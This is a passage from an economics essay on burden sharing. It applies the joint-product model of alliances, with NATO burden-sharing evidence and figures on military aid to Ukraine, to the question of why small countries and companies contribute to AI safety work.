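| Equal and high (*v* = 2 for both) | 10.25 | 2.18 | 1.02 | 2.18 |

Without private benefits, the small actor contributes nothing. When private benefits are proportional to size, it contributes about half its size, but the large actor's burden is still almost three times as large. Increasing the proportional benefits brings the burdens closer together but never reverses their order because, relative to size, both actors have the same private reason to contribute and the large actor always has the stronger public reason. When *v* is five times size for both actors, the large actor's burden is 5.9 and the small actor's is 5.1.

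The burden reverses only in the last row, where both actors get a private benefit of 2. That is twice the small actor's size but only a fifth of the large actor's.

### How much private benefit a reversal takes

Rearranging the stopping rule gives each actor's burden as (*v*/*s*) × *Q*/(*Q* − *s*). The small actor therefore carries the heavier burden when

(small actor's *v*/*s*) ÷ (large actor's *v*/*s*) > (*Q* − small *s*) ÷ (*Q* − large *s*).

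The left side of this reversal condition compares the two private benefits relative to size, and the right side reflects the large actor's stronger interest in the public good. In the last row of the table, the left side is 10 and the right side is about 4.7, so the burden reverses. It does not reverse with proportional benefits, where the left side is 1 and the right side is 2.7, or with equal but low benefits, where the left side is 10 and the right side is 18. A private benefit that does not grow with size can therefore still be too small to reverse the burden.

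The condition is awkward to apply in advance because the total *Q* depends on what the actors do. For two actors, an equivalent version uses only their sizes and private benefits. The small actor's *v*/*s* must exceed the large actor's by more than the difference in their sizes divided by the sum of their sizes. In the example, this threshold is 9/11, or about 0.82. In the last row, the gap in *v*/*s* is 2 minus 0.2, or 1.8, which is enough. With equal but low benefits, the gap is 0.45, which is too small.

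The required gap stays below 1 however unequal the actors are, so a small actor can overcontribute even next to a much larger one, but its private benefit has to be substantial. If the larger actor's private benefit is negligible for its size, a *v* equal to *s* is enough for the small actor to overcontribute. The small actor would then spend as much for private reasons alone as the total it would want spent for public ones.

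Contributions from third parties make a reversal easier. The first version of the condition applies to any two contributors in a larger group, as long as *Q* includes everyone's contributions. If others raised the total to 20, the right side would fall from 4.7 to 1.9. The extra spill-ins would reduce the large actor's public reason to contribute, while the small actor had little to begin with. Small actors are therefore more likely to overcontribute in a well-funded field than in one that depends on a single large contributor.

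Even with the reversal in the table, the group falls well short of the best total. With high and equal private benefits, the two actors would do best together with a total of 15, but they provide only 12.4, or 83 per cent of it. Without private benefits, they provide 10 out of a best total of 11, or 91 per cent. Private benefits raise the best total by more than they raise the amount provided.

The example also assumes that both actors face the same costs, that all contributions add together, and that private and public benefits are independent, so neither actor matches the other's efforts. Different functions would change the exact thresholds, but the large actor would still have the stronger public motive, and a private benefit would still have to outweigh it.

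### NATO's infrastructure bill

NATO's members divided the cost of shared pipelines and depots by negotiated percentages. In the founding paper on alliances, Olson and Zeckhauser found that allies with smaller national incomes tended to pay a larger share of their income for this infrastructure, the reverse of the pattern in military spending. The rank correlation was −0.538, which is statistically significant with 14 countries. The following percentages, calculated from their figures for 1960, show the contrast.

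| Member | Share of the allies' combined income (%) | Share of military spending (%) | Share of infrastructure costs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63.0 | 74.2 | 37.0 |
| Germany | 7.9 | 3.7 | 13.8 |
| Belgium | 1.4 | 0.7 | 4.4 |
| Denmark | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Norway | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Portugal | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Norway's share of the infrastructure bill was about four times its share of income, while its share of military spending was little more than half its share of income. The United States' share of military spending was higher than its share of income, but its share of infrastructure costs was much lower.

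Olson and Zeckhauser cite several private benefits as reasons. The facilities were all in continental Europe and eventually became the property of their host countries, which also earned foreign currency from the construction. Because the whole programme cost little compared with the armies, a small country could gain some prestige cheaply by offering to pay a larger percentage.

Olson and Zeckhauser thought the agreed percentages mattered more than the private benefits. An ally that raises its own army pays the full cost of every additional soldier, whereas an ally committed to 2 per cent of the infrastructure bill pays only 2 per cent of the cost of the next depot and cannot leave the bill to others. This removes the tendency for large members to pay too much, but it does not by itself explain why small members paid more than their proportional share. To explain that, they suggest that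 small members may pay a larger percentage of their incomes if they also gain more than average from their contributions.

The whole infrastructure programme combined agreed percentages with local gains, so the two causes cannot be separated using its figures. The figures also record the outcome of a negotiation, so they do not show what each country would have volunteered. The infrastructure result therefore supports the joint-product model less than it first appears to. Portugal provides slight evidence for private benefits, though it is only one country. It spent heavily on an army it could use in Africa, but its share of the infrastructure bill was slightly below its share of income.

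### Four tests for a private benefit

The model suggests four tests for any private benefit that might explain overcontribution to AI safety. The benefit must go only to contributors, depend on the actor's own effort, grow less than proportionally with the actor's size, and be large compared with the cost of contributing.

A good reputation is excludable only if it attaches to the contributor. In *Green Clubs*, van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010) model programmes in which firms voluntarily meet environmental standards. Members gain a reputation that outsiders do not get, and everyone gains a cleaner environment. But members can crowd each other, since a label may impress people less when every firm has it. In AI, a company known for careful testing might win customers from a careless rival. If its care only makes the public trust AI companies in general, the rival also receives that benefit as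 a spill-in.

Olson and Zeckhauser note that some countries may supply additional forces in return for more influence over alliance policy. This influence is harder to classify because it is a private benefit that also changes the public good. A country that gets the policy it wants then values the alliance more and contributes still more, while countries that gave way contribute less. If influence over AI safety standards worked like this, a small early advantage in drafting them could grow into a lasting difference in contributions.

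Some benefits are exclusive but do not depend on how much the actor contributes. Suppose a network of safety institutes admits any country with an institute and gives each member the same seat. A country with three testers gets as much status from membership as one with three hundred. The seat can explain why a country opens an institute, but not why it hires a fourth tester. In the joint-product condition, *m* is high until the country joins and zero afterwards.

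The actor might also be able to get the private benefit more cheaply in another way. Kotchen (2003), in *Impure Public Goods and the Comparative Statics of Environmentally Friendly Consumption*, includes this possibility in a model of "green" products, where people can buy a conventional product and donate to the environment separately. A company that wants good engineers could pay higher salaries instead of doing more safety research. If higher salaries attract engineers just as well for less money, recruitment gives the company little reason to do the research.

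Whether private benefits lead small actors to bear a larger burden relative to their size than large actors depends mostly on how those benefits vary with size. The value of customer trust probably grows with a company's sales, so it may be roughly proportional to size. Such a benefit narrows the gap between large and small actors' burdens but does not reverse it. Prestige may vary less with size. If one well-run summit or respected testing team earns similar attention for Singapore and the United States, it is worth much more to Singapore relative to its economy. Other benefits could favour large actors even after allowing for size. Early access to a model, for example, may be worth most to a government with many experts to study it.

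The private benefit must also be large compared with the cost, because a small actor gets so little of the public benefit. When the burden reverses in the invented example, the public benefit covers about 80 per cent of the cost of the large actor's last unit but only 8 per cent of the small actor's, so the private benefit has to cover the other 92 per cent. The small actor's contribution is close to an ordinary purchase that happens to help others. Evidence therefore has to show that small actors' private gain from safety work covers most of what they spend, not just that they gain something.

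### Choosing work with a high private return

So far, α and β have been fixed, which assumes there is only one kind of contribution. But contributors can often choose among several kinds, and they will favour work with a high private return even if other work would do more for everyone else.

Suppose two safety projects each cost 1. An open study of how models deceive their users gives its sponsor a private benefit of 0.2 and is worth 10 to the world. A testing service gives its sponsor a private benefit of 1.2 and is worth 2 to the world. A large actor that receives 40 per cent of the world's benefit values the study at 4.2 and the service at 2, so it prefers the study. A small actor that receives 1 per cent values the study at 0.3, less than its cost, and the service at 1.22, so it funds the service and leaves the study to others. The numbers are invented, but in general the bias towards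 private returns is stronger for small actors because they receive less of the public benefit.

Foreign aid shows a similar pattern. Olson and Zeckhauser observed that donor countries often concentrated their aid on their past or present colonies, where they had special interests, although the donors also shared an interest in helping poor countries generally develop. Such aid may still do good, but the more a donor chooses recipients for its own reasons, the less other donors gain from its spending.

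New opportunities for privately rewarding work can even reduce the public good. *Green Markets and Private Provision of Public Goods* (Kotchen, 2006) shows that products combining a private good with an environmental benefit can help or harm the environment under reasonable conditions. They can do harm because people who used to donate directly may buy the mixed product instead, which can do less for the environment per dollar. By analogy, an AI company might move money from open research into reliability work that its customers reward. Other companies and countries could then benefit less from its safety spending even as that spending grew.

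This also complicates comparisons of burdens based on spending. Suppose the small actor funds the testing service, the large actor funds the study, and the small actor spends twice as much relative to its size. Measured by spending, the small actor carries twice the burden. But each unit it spends is worth a fifth as much to the world, so relative to its size it supplies only 40 per cent as much public benefit as the large actor.

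## Other explanations for large contributions by small actors

A small country or company can contribute heavily to AI safety without profiting from it. Its leaders may care about safety, which raises what safety is worth to the actor. It may be unusually good at the work, or someone else may be paying, and either lowers the price of contributing, *p*. The aggregation rule can also matter because it changes β, the amount that one more unit adds to the common total, and a large ally may penalize the actor for giving too little. These explanations all fit the rule that an actor contributes until α*m* + β*M* = *p*, so they are easy to confuse with the joint-product model, and high spending alone cannot show why a small actor spends.

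### Conviction and the warm glow

In 2019, three people at OpenAI, then still a small laboratory, published *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. The paper mostly analyses AI companies as if they cared only about profit, but it treats this as an implausible worst case. People who care about the effects of companies' products also run, invest in and work for those companies, and such motives rarely conflict with safety. The paper was itself a free contribution from a small actor. Conviction is a natural explanation for it, although such work also improves a laboratory's reputation.

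One form of conviction is what economists call pure altruism, which means wanting the world to be safe without minding who makes it so. It raises *M*, the value of the public benefit, but it has to be very strong to explain overcontribution. In the earlier invented example, with no private benefits, an actor a tenth the size of the other gives nothing unless it values safety more than ten times as much as the other does, relative to its size. A purely altruistic actor would also stop contributing if someone else did the job.

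Other people want to be the ones who help. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, argued that donors may also act from social pressure, guilt, sympathy or a desire for a "warm glow", the pleasure of giving. An impure altruist cares both about the cause and about giving to it. Economists often write such a person's satisfaction as

(1 − *a* − *w*) ln *x* + *a* ln *Q* + *w* ln *q*,

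where *x* is what the giver keeps for other things, *Q* is the total given and *q* is the giver's own gift. The weight *a* measures altruism and *w* the warm glow. The last term has the same form as the private benefit *v* ln *q* in the earlier example. Nobody else feels the giver's glow, and other people's gifts do not produce it, so formally it is a private benefit.

If the satisfaction of giving counts as a private benefit, no evidence could prove the joint-product model wrong, because one can always say that a small actor gave as much as it did because it enjoyed giving that much. *Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2017) acknowledges that, without restrictions on people's preferences, impure altruism makes no testable predictions beyond what it assumes about the warm glow.

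The usual evidence for the warm glow comes from crowd-out, the amount by which people cut their gifts when others give more. If the government taxes a donor a dollar and gives it to the donor's favourite charity, a pure altruist gives exactly a dollar less, which is complete crowd-out. Field studies found much smaller cuts, and Andreoni showed that a private value of giving would account for them. But economists designed the warm-glow model to fit this finding, as Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues complained in a 2014 version of their paper, so finding incomplete crowd-out again adds little support for the model.

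The same level of crowd-out can also result from very different motives. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues consider a donor who has $40 to spend when others give $10, and whose crowd-out is 80 per cent. This donor could have *a* = 0.40 and *w* = 0.10, in which case altruism matters more, or *a* = 0 and *w* = 0.80. In the second case, the donor doesn't care about the charity's work and always gives away 80 per cent of income, so a dollar of tax cuts the gift by 80 cents.

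Under fairly mild assumptions, the warm-glow model implies that crowd-out should fall as others give more, because another dollar then does less for the cause but still gives the donor a warm glow. This prediction was not built into the model, so researchers could use it as a proper test. They paired each participant with a child whose house had been badly damaged by fire. Participants could add to a fixed sum for the child's books, which the Red Cross would deliver. As predicted, crowd-out was lower when the fixed sum was high (82 per cent) than when it was low (97 per cent). Even so, in the 2014 analysis the average weight on warm glow was less than a twentieth of the weight on altruism.

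A similar test on AI safety institutes could show that some private benefit exists, but not whether it comes from the satisfaction of giving or from customers. EconPort's handbook entry *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow* even lists prestige and respect alongside guilt and sympathy as reasons to give. The joint-product model is worth testing on AI only if "private benefit" is limited to rewards from other people, such as sales, recruits or access to models, so that warm glow becomes a rival explanation. Researchers must also name these rewards in advance and measure them separately from the contribution.

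Conviction is an alternative to the joint-product model only when it is held by the people who control the budget. If engineers prefer to work for careful companies, a profit-seeking firm gains recruits by being careful, and those recruits are a private benefit, which fits the joint-product model. If budget holders' conviction explains the spending, the spending should continue despite a loss of customers or recruits, but may change when a founder leaves or voters elect a different government.

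### Comparative advantage

*Collective Goods, Comparative Advantage, and Alliance Efficiency* (Olson and Zeckhauser 1967), a follow-up to the pair's founding paper, studies allies that differ in what they do well. An actor has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others do to perform the task, even if others are better at it. Suppose that in a year an American engineer can either run ten safety tests or write software worth $2 million, while an engineer in Singapore can either run five tests or write software worth $250,000. The American is better at both, but each American test costs $200,000 in lost software, while each Singaporean test costs $50,000.

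A fourfold advantage like this may still be too small to make Singapore pay for the tests. In the Atlantis example, Big Atlantis values defence ten times as much as Little Atlantis, so Little Atlantis takes over supply only if its unit price is less than a tenth of Big Atlantis's. At a price of 0.08, compared with Big Atlantis's price of 1, it would supply 125 units and Big Atlantis none. On Jones's figures, the United States has more than fifty times as much at stake in preventing an AI catastrophe as Singapore. Low costs are therefore a better reason for the United States to buy tests from Singapore than for Singapore to provide them for free.

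A lower price also raises an actor's output more than it raises its spending. At 0.08 a unit, Little Atlantis supplies 125 units and spends 10, the same as it would spend alone at a price of 1. If the price halves to 0.04, it supplies 250 units and still spends 10. Comparing budgets could therefore miss much of what a low-cost actor contributes.

Neutrality may be the best example in AI, because large actors cannot get it by spending more. A company cannot be its own independent tester, and the United States cannot be a neutral host for its own talks with China. Singapore brought together researchers from both countries and elsewhere to agree on a list of safety research priorities, according to Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*. Britain may have a similar advantage in testing. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK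 AI safety* (2026) reports that Britain has no major AI developers but wants a leading role in evaluating AI. A government with no major domestic developer to protect may find it easier to publish bad test results. But hosting and testing attract attention, so prestige-seeking could also explain these examples.

If comparative advantage is the main reason small actors contribute so much, they should concentrate on what they do cheaply, and large actors should often pay them for it. The joint-product model predicts that a small actor will choose work with a high private return, even if another country could do it for less. Comparative advantage would not easily explain why a small state would build an expensive copy of a test centre it could already use abroad.

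### Weakest links and best efforts

In the cases discussed so far, the group gets the sum of its members' contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other aggregation rules. Under a weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides. Under a best-effort rule, which Hirshleifer called "best-shot", it gets as much as its largest contributor provides, and smaller contributions add nothing.

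The weakest-link rule can shift the heavier burden to the small actor even when contributing brings no private benefit. Suppose Big and Little Atlantis each build part of a sea wall, and the water comes in over the lower part. They value the next unit of height at 100/*Q* and 10/*Q*, as before, and each pays 1 per unit. Little Atlantis builds no higher than 10. Big Atlantis would like 100, but anything above 10 on its side is wasted, so it stops at 10 too. Both spend the same amount, but Little Atlantis has a tenth as much at stake, so its burden relative to its stake is ten times as large. They may build even less if they distrust each other, because neither gains by building higher than it expects the other to.

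At a height of 10, raising both parts by one unit would cost 2 and be worth 10 to Big Atlantis alone, so it should offer to pay for Little Atlantis's part. Under a best-effort rule, by contrast, Big Atlantis would provide 100 units by itself, and 10 units from Little Atlantis would add nothing.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these rules on people who took turns contributing. As they expected, players free-rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-effort rule. Governments face similar incentives, though they may not behave like laboratory players.

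Protecting a dangerous model from theft is close to a weakest-link task, since thieves need only one badly guarded copy. Refusing to help with an attack is too, because an attacker can use whichever capable model has the poorest safeguards. A small company such as Cohere therefore matters here if its models are powerful enough to be dangerous. Restraint in releasing models follows a similar rule, since the least restrained leading developer sets the frontier. A better way to detect deception, or a good testing guide, is closer to a best-effort good because everyone can use the best version. Incident reports and tests in different languages mostly add up, as long as they don't duplicate each other.

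The weakest-link rule can explain why a small actor matches the contributions of others, but not why it exceeds them, because a country that stores powerful models gains nothing by guarding them much better than everyone else. The rule doesn't apply to a country that stores no powerful models, since it has nothing to guard.

If this explanation is right, small actors should raise their safeguards when others do, whether or not customers notice. Under a best-effort rule, they should not produce a weaker version of something that already exists. If they do, the more likely reason is a private benefit or conviction. Singapore's and Canada's recent papers do not show such duplication because they cover different subjects.

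### Someone else pays

Outside money can make a small actor look more generous than it is. In the earlier example, a small country spends 1 on AI safety and carries twice the burden of a much larger one. If a foreign foundation provided 0.6 of that 1, the small country paid only 0.4 and its burden is a fifth lower than the large country's, even though the same laboratories do the same work.

Crediting the UK's Alignment Project fund of over £27 million entirely to Britain overstates Britain's contribution, because OpenAI, Microsoft and others also contributed. Philanthropists are also directing money at smaller AI powers. In 2026 Astralis Foundation, working with Macroscopic Ventures, invited proposals on how "middle powers" such as Britain, Canada and Singapore could make AI safer. It expected to award about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Applications closed on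 23 October, and these figures are for planned spending.

Nvidia, the American chipmaker, made a much larger offer that month: $250 million of computing over five years, or $50 million a year, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026) reports that the offer included no cash and that Nvidia had not yet contracted any of the computing. It still had to choose providers, settle the technical design and agree on commercial terms. Its cloud partners in Britain would supply the computing from machines there. Most of it would go to the wider British safety community, and some to Imperial College London, the Oxford-led BOLD laboratory and SOFAIR, a project led by University College London.

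Nvidia also stands to gain from the offer. Dina points out that the offer would fund access to computing that Nvidia's partners sell and that runs on Nvidia's chips. The research would also use Nvidia's OpenShell, a software environment for agents, and Sentry, a reference design. The gift could therefore bring Nvidia customers and free testing of its products. The $250 million figure is Nvidia's own valuation, which may be well above what the computing costs it to provide. This looks like a joint product, but the contributor that gets the private benefit is one of the world's largest companies.

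The gift's effect on British spending would help show whether the government values its own contribution as well as the total amount of safety research. If it cared only about the total, it could cut its own budget as Nvidia's computing arrived. Otherwise it would cut less, and it might even spend more, since cheap computing makes each additional researcher more productive. However, it may be hard to tell how much of the support is new. According to the University of Oxford, Nvidia has long given grants, computing and engineering help to the teams behind BOLD.

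If outside money is the main reason a small actor contributes so much, its work should follow the donor's priorities and shrink when the donor leaves. A small actor that gets a strong private benefit from the work would keep paying for at least part of it.

### Pressure from large actors

A small ally may also contribute because it fears losing a large ally's support. Suppose a safety project costs the small ally 100 and brings it a public benefit of 8. It would not fund any projects for that benefit alone. But if the large ally will withdraw support worth 500 from anyone who funds fewer than five projects, the small ally funds five and no more, because their cost after the public benefit is 460, which is less than the support is worth.

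The support a small actor gets from a large ally in return for contributing is formally a private benefit too, so pressure from the ally is hard to separate from the joint-product model. The main difference is who controls the reward. Customers or recruits may respond to each improvement, whereas a large ally rewards whatever it asked for. If pressure explains the contributions, small actors should cluster at the level the ally demands, cut back when it loses interest, and prefer contributions that are easy to see.

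There seems to be no documented case of a large AI power using threats to make a small one pay for safety work. President Trump's withdrawal of the 2023 safety order provides a rough test, because it should have weakened any pressure from Washington. The international network of institutes carried on, which suggests that most members had other reasons to take part. But the United States remained a member, and the network later dropped "safety" from its name. American preferences may have influenced how members described their work more than whether they did it.

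Dependence can also influence a laboratory without a threat. A British laboratory that relied on Nvidia for computing power might avoid research that would embarrass the company, even if Nvidia never asked it to. Fear of losing support would change which safety work the laboratory did, but perhaps not how much.

### What should happen when rewards or money disappear

The clearest evidence would come from a change that removes only one motive. For example, if Nvidia never agrees on terms with its British partners, researchers could see which projects go ahead anyway. Changes rarely affect just one motive, though, since a company that loses customers may soon lose investors too. In the table, private rewards are the customers, recruits, influence over standards, status or access to models that an actor gains by contributing. They exclude warm glow and any support that a large actor threatens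 to withdraw.

| Explanation | If private rewards disappear | If outside money disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Joint-product model | Small actors cut back sharply, perhaps to nothing | They keep funding work that still rewards them |
| Conviction | Spending holds until the decision-makers change | They keep spending their own money, though they may achieve less |
| Comparative advantage | Cheap work continues if its public benefit covers the cost or large actors buy it | Work that large actors were buying stops |
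| Weakest-link rule | Small actors still protect themselves up to the level they want | Safeguards fall to that level if others had paid for more |
| Best-effort rule | Small actors stop duplicating what others do better | A small actor that led only because of grants drops out |
| Outside funding | Little changes while the donor keeps paying | Most of the work stops |
| Pressure from large actors | Little changes while the threat remains | Small actors still do what the large one demands, if they can afford it |

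## How well the joint-product model explains military alliances

Modest private benefits can eliminate the exploitation of large allies by small ones, and greater benefits can reverse it. A near-zero correlation between allies' size and their burden is consistent with exploitation having disappeared, but only a clearly negative correlation shows that it has reversed. Decades of research on NATO have produced a lot of evidence that exploitation can disappear, but very little that it reverses.

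### Three kinds of test

The oldest test ranks allies by GDP and by the share of GDP they spend on defence, and measures how well the two orders agree. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of allies and *d* is the gap between an ally's two ranks. If five allies rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by size and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 by burden, the squared gaps add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. Only ranks count, so the enormous American budget cannot dominate the result. The weakness is that NATO has few members. With 27 allies, ρ has to reach about 0.38 before researchers can rule out chance at the usual 5 per cent level, so they can easily miss a real but moderate link. By the same standard, which allows for a link in either direction, even the 1964 correlation of 0.490 among 14 allies would just have failed.

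The second test compares each ally's share of the burden with its share of the benefits. An ally's burden share is its part of NATO's total military spending. Its benefit share is usually the average of its shares of NATO's GDP, population and exposed borders, meaning coastlines and frontiers with countries outside the alliance. Researchers then use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the gaps between allies' two shares by size and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative gaps separately. If one sum is much smaller than the other, most allies are paying too little or too much, and the test rejects the hypothesis that burdens match benefits.

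This test is weaker evidence for private benefits than it looks. GDP and population measure what an alliance protects, but the protection may be a pure public good. The test also checks only whether overpayments and underpayments balance. If two allies each receive half the benefits, but one pays 80% of the spending and the other pays 20%, the gaps are +30 and −30 percentage points. They balance even though neither ally pays in proportion to its benefits.

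The third kind of test uses regressions to estimate how an ally responds to its spill-ins. If defence is a pure public good, spill-ins work like extra income, so a country that puts a tenth of any additional income into defence should cut its own spending by 90 cents for each extra dollar of spill-in. A much smaller cut, or an increase, means that spill-ins matter separately from income. They do in the joint-product model, because an ally's army cannot replace every benefit of a country's own. The main difficulty is that a new threat makes all allies spend more at once, which can look as if they are responding to each other.

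### How the link faded after 1966

In *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, Sandler and Shimizu review earlier rank correlations between allies' size and their defense burdens. The studies agree closely that the link weakened in the late 1960s. Todd Sandler and John Forbes (1980) found a significant correlation from 1960 to 1966, but between 1967 and 1975 it was significant only in 1973. Khanna and Sandler extended the series to 1992 and found no significant correlation after 1966. Sandler and Murdoch found none from 1988 to 1999. Oneal and Elrod, who measured how much of the variation in burdens GDP explained, put the change at 1968.

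The usual explanation is flexible response, NATO's 1967 shift towards conventional forces. The timing doesn't fit perfectly, because Bruce Russett's study of 1950 to 1967 found the correlation already declining after 1961. The shift also affected every ally at once, so anything else that changed in the late 1960s could have contributed.

Regressions give more direct evidence that the doctrine affected spending. In 1984 Murdoch and Sandler regressed each ally's military spending on its income and its allies' spending in the previous year, and allowed the response to allies' spending to change with the doctrine. After the doctrine changed, allies became less inclined to cut their own spending when others spent more, or more inclined to raise it. In a 1990 study of ten allies from 1956 to 1987, they tested whether each ally sets its spending separately or through a cost-sharing process in which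 it pays according to what it gains. The results mostly favoured separate decisions, as the joint-product model assumes.

The comparison of burdens and benefits is less convincing. Sandler and Forbes found a closer match in 1975 than in 1960, as the joint-product model predicts. But Khanna and Sandler could not reject a match in 1965 either, when the rank correlations still showed exploitation. The test can miss overpayment by large allies, so it is a poor guide to whether that overpayment has stopped. Similarly, in 1999 the United States paid 55.5 per cent of NATO's military spending and received about 26 per cent of the benefits by one of Sandler and Shimizu's measures. The test still found no significant mismatch, because it treats the United States as one ally among 18, however large the gap.

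### Did exploitation return?

Sandler and Shimizu saw several reasons why exploitation might return in the 2000s. NATO had taken on missions in places such as Afghanistan, where success would benefit every ally whether or not it sent troops. It had also admitted many poorer members that cared more about defending their own territory, and only a few of the richer allies could afford the newest weapons. But many poorer members were spending a larger share of GDP on defence than rich ones such as Germany and Canada, so Sandler and Shimizu did not expect the usual correlation to show exploitation, except perhaps in 2010.

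Their results are mixed. From 2003, burdens no longer matched benefits on the standard measure. By 2010 the United States and Britain were the only allies whose share of the spending exceeded their share of the benefits. They caution that some American spending serves commitments outside NATO, which makes the imbalance look larger than it is. Weighting each type of benefit equally also distorts the comparison. Canada's long northern coast gave it about 17 per cent of NATO's benefits in 2010, against 2 per cent of the spending, although few people would say Canada faced that much danger.

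The correlation between size and burden, however, was not significant in any year from 1999 to 2010. It became significant only when Sandler and Shimizu added foreign aid and UN peacekeeping to defence spending. On this broader measure, it reached 0.54 in 2010, compared with 0.27 for defence alone. But 2010 was the year after a deep recession, and several poorer members had just cut their budgets. Latvia's defence spending fell from 2.63 to 1.15 per cent of GDP in a single year, which looks more like the result of a fiscal emergency than a decision to let others pay.

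*Free riding in NATO after the Rise of Russia* (Pedersen, Ohrt and Svendsen, 2023) repeated the analysis for 2009 to 2019, with up to 28 allies. The table gives selected results from both papers. An asterisk marks a correlation significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Year | Study | Size and burden | Holding income per person constant | Also holding exposed borders constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
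| 1999 | Sandler and Shimizu | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 2004 | Sandler and Shimizu | 0.14 | 0.39* | 0.15 |
| 2009 | Sandler and Shimizu | −0.02 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| 2009 | Pedersen and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 2010 | Sandler and Shimizu | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 2010 | Pedersen and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.40* | 0.17 |
| 2012 | Pedersen and colleagues | 0.40* | 0.51* | 0.23 |
| 2018 | Pedersen and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.27 | −0.12 |

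Without adjustments, the link between an ally's size and its burden was significant only in 2012 and had shrunk to 0.01 by 2019. When Pedersen and colleagues compared allies with similar incomes per person, larger allies carried heavier burdens in most years from 2010 to 2017. The link disappeared again when they held exposed borders constant. They conclude that allies with borders to guard have a private reason to spend, which reduces free-riding. That is plausible, but large countries also tend to have long borders, so holding borders constant may remove part of the effect of size.

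They also report that every ally except the United States had a larger share of the benefits than of the costs, and they take this net gain as a reason why small allies contribute. This is weak support for the joint-product model, because a free-rider also gains more than it contributes. A net gain therefore doesn't show whether an ally contributes because of private benefits or leaves the costs to the United States.

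The two studies use the same method on nearly the same countries but find different correlations for 2009, −0.02 and 0.25. Their spending figures come from different datasets, published about nine years apart. Neither correlation is significant, but the difference shows how easily a ranking of about 27 countries can change, even with an official definition of military spending.

None of these correlations is significantly negative. As a group, NATO's small members no longer carry clearly lighter burdens than large members, but they do not carry heavier ones either.

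Greece and Turkey each spent a larger share of GDP on defence than the United States did in every year from 1999 to 2002. Sandler and Shimizu attribute this to the two countries' rivalry and their disputes over Cyprus. Private benefits thus led two smaller allies to carry a heavier burden than the largest one by the usual measure, share of GDP. But Greece's spending did not necessarily benefit its allies very much, because a Greek tank facing Turkey adds little to the defence of Norway.

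### What happens when one ally changes

Runje and Kotarski (2026), in *Moving NATO Burden Sharing into the Future*, followed each member over time, from 1990 or its year of entry until 2019, whereas rank correlations compare different countries in the same year. Their model controls for everything about a country that stays the same, such as its location, and everything that affects all members in a given year. They found that when a member's GDP grew by 1 per cent, its military spending grew by about 0.84 per cent.

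If that figure were exact, a country whose economy doubled would spend 79 per cent more on defence, and its burden would fall by about a tenth. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.27 to 1.41, and any value above 1 would mean that a country's burden rises as its economy grows, so the estimate is compatible with either a falling or a rising burden.

Even a precise estimate would not show whether small allies spend a smaller share of GDP than large ones, because the model removes lasting differences between countries. Suppose Latvia always spends 1 per cent of its GDP on defence and Germany always spends 3 per cent. Each country's spending grows in proportion to its GDP, so the estimate would be 1, although Germany's burden is three times as heavy. Runje and Kotarski conclude that economic size is central to burden-sharing, but they measure how spending changes with size, and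 a country can spend more as it grows without carrying a heavier burden. They also do not include other allies' spending as a variable, so they do not test how members respond to spill-ins.

Their finding about borders is more useful for the joint-product model. When Poland joined NATO in 1999, for example, Germany's border with Poland stopped being exposed. On average, a 10 per cent fall in a member's exposed border went with a fall of roughly 2.5 per cent in its military spending. Comparing each country with its own past rules out the explanation that countries with long borders happen to be more military-minded. The finding suggests that allies spend less when they have less of their own border to guard.

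Private benefits should also make free-riding vary with the kind of spending. A country can employ soldiers at home, where they also help with floods and support local businesses, while leaving the protection of distant shipping lanes to the US Navy. In 2024, George and Sandler tested for free-riding in each category of spending using spatial methods, which estimate how each ally's spending depends on the others'. According to Runje and Kotarski, George and Sandler found that free-riding differed across personnel, equipment and infrastructure. The joint-product model predicts such differences, but they could also arise if some kinds of spending are easier to postpone.

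### Aid to Ukraine

Military aid to Ukraine since 2022 is the clearest reversal. The figures below come from a Peterson Institute study of aid up to October 2025, as reported in Militarnyi's *Denmark Leads Military Aid to Ukraine as Share of GDP* and Euromaidan Press' *Denmark gives most to Ukraine relative to GDP* (2026).

| Donor | Military aid as a share of GDP (%) |
|---|---|
| Denmark | 2.75 |
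| Estonia | 2.63 |
| Lithuania | 1.91 |
| Latvia | 1.64 |
| Sweden | 1.42 |
| Norway | 1.00 |
| United Kingdom | 0.50 |
| United States | 0.32 |
| Canada | 0.25 |
| Italy | 0.09 |
| Greece | 0.08 |
| Spain | 0.06 |

Denmark's burden was almost nine times that of the United States. France and Germany were also among the lowest bilateral donors for their size, according to SCEEUS's *Pledges and Priorities* (2025). Bilateral figures exclude aid given through the European Union, which had provided Ukraine with €67 billion in financial aid by October 2025. Members contribute to the EU's budget roughly in proportion to their incomes, so counting this money would add a similar percentage of GDP to the French and Estonian figures and barely change the gap between them.

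Small countries are at the bottom of the ranking as well as the top. Euromaidan Press reports that Hungary, Cyprus, Austria and Malta each gave less than 0.01 per cent of GDP in military aid. The St. Louis Fed's *Determinants of Foreign Aid to Ukraine* (2026) looked at all bilateral aid from 41 donors between 2022 and 2025 and found no strong link between the size of an economy and the share of it that went to Ukraine. The strong predictors were being in Europe, which multiplied the predicted share by about 14, and being an ally of the United States, which multiplied it by about 33. These multipliers are so large partly because the donors include countries such as China and India, which are neither. Across all the donors, then, small countries did not exploit large ones, and the reverse pattern appeared only among particular small states.

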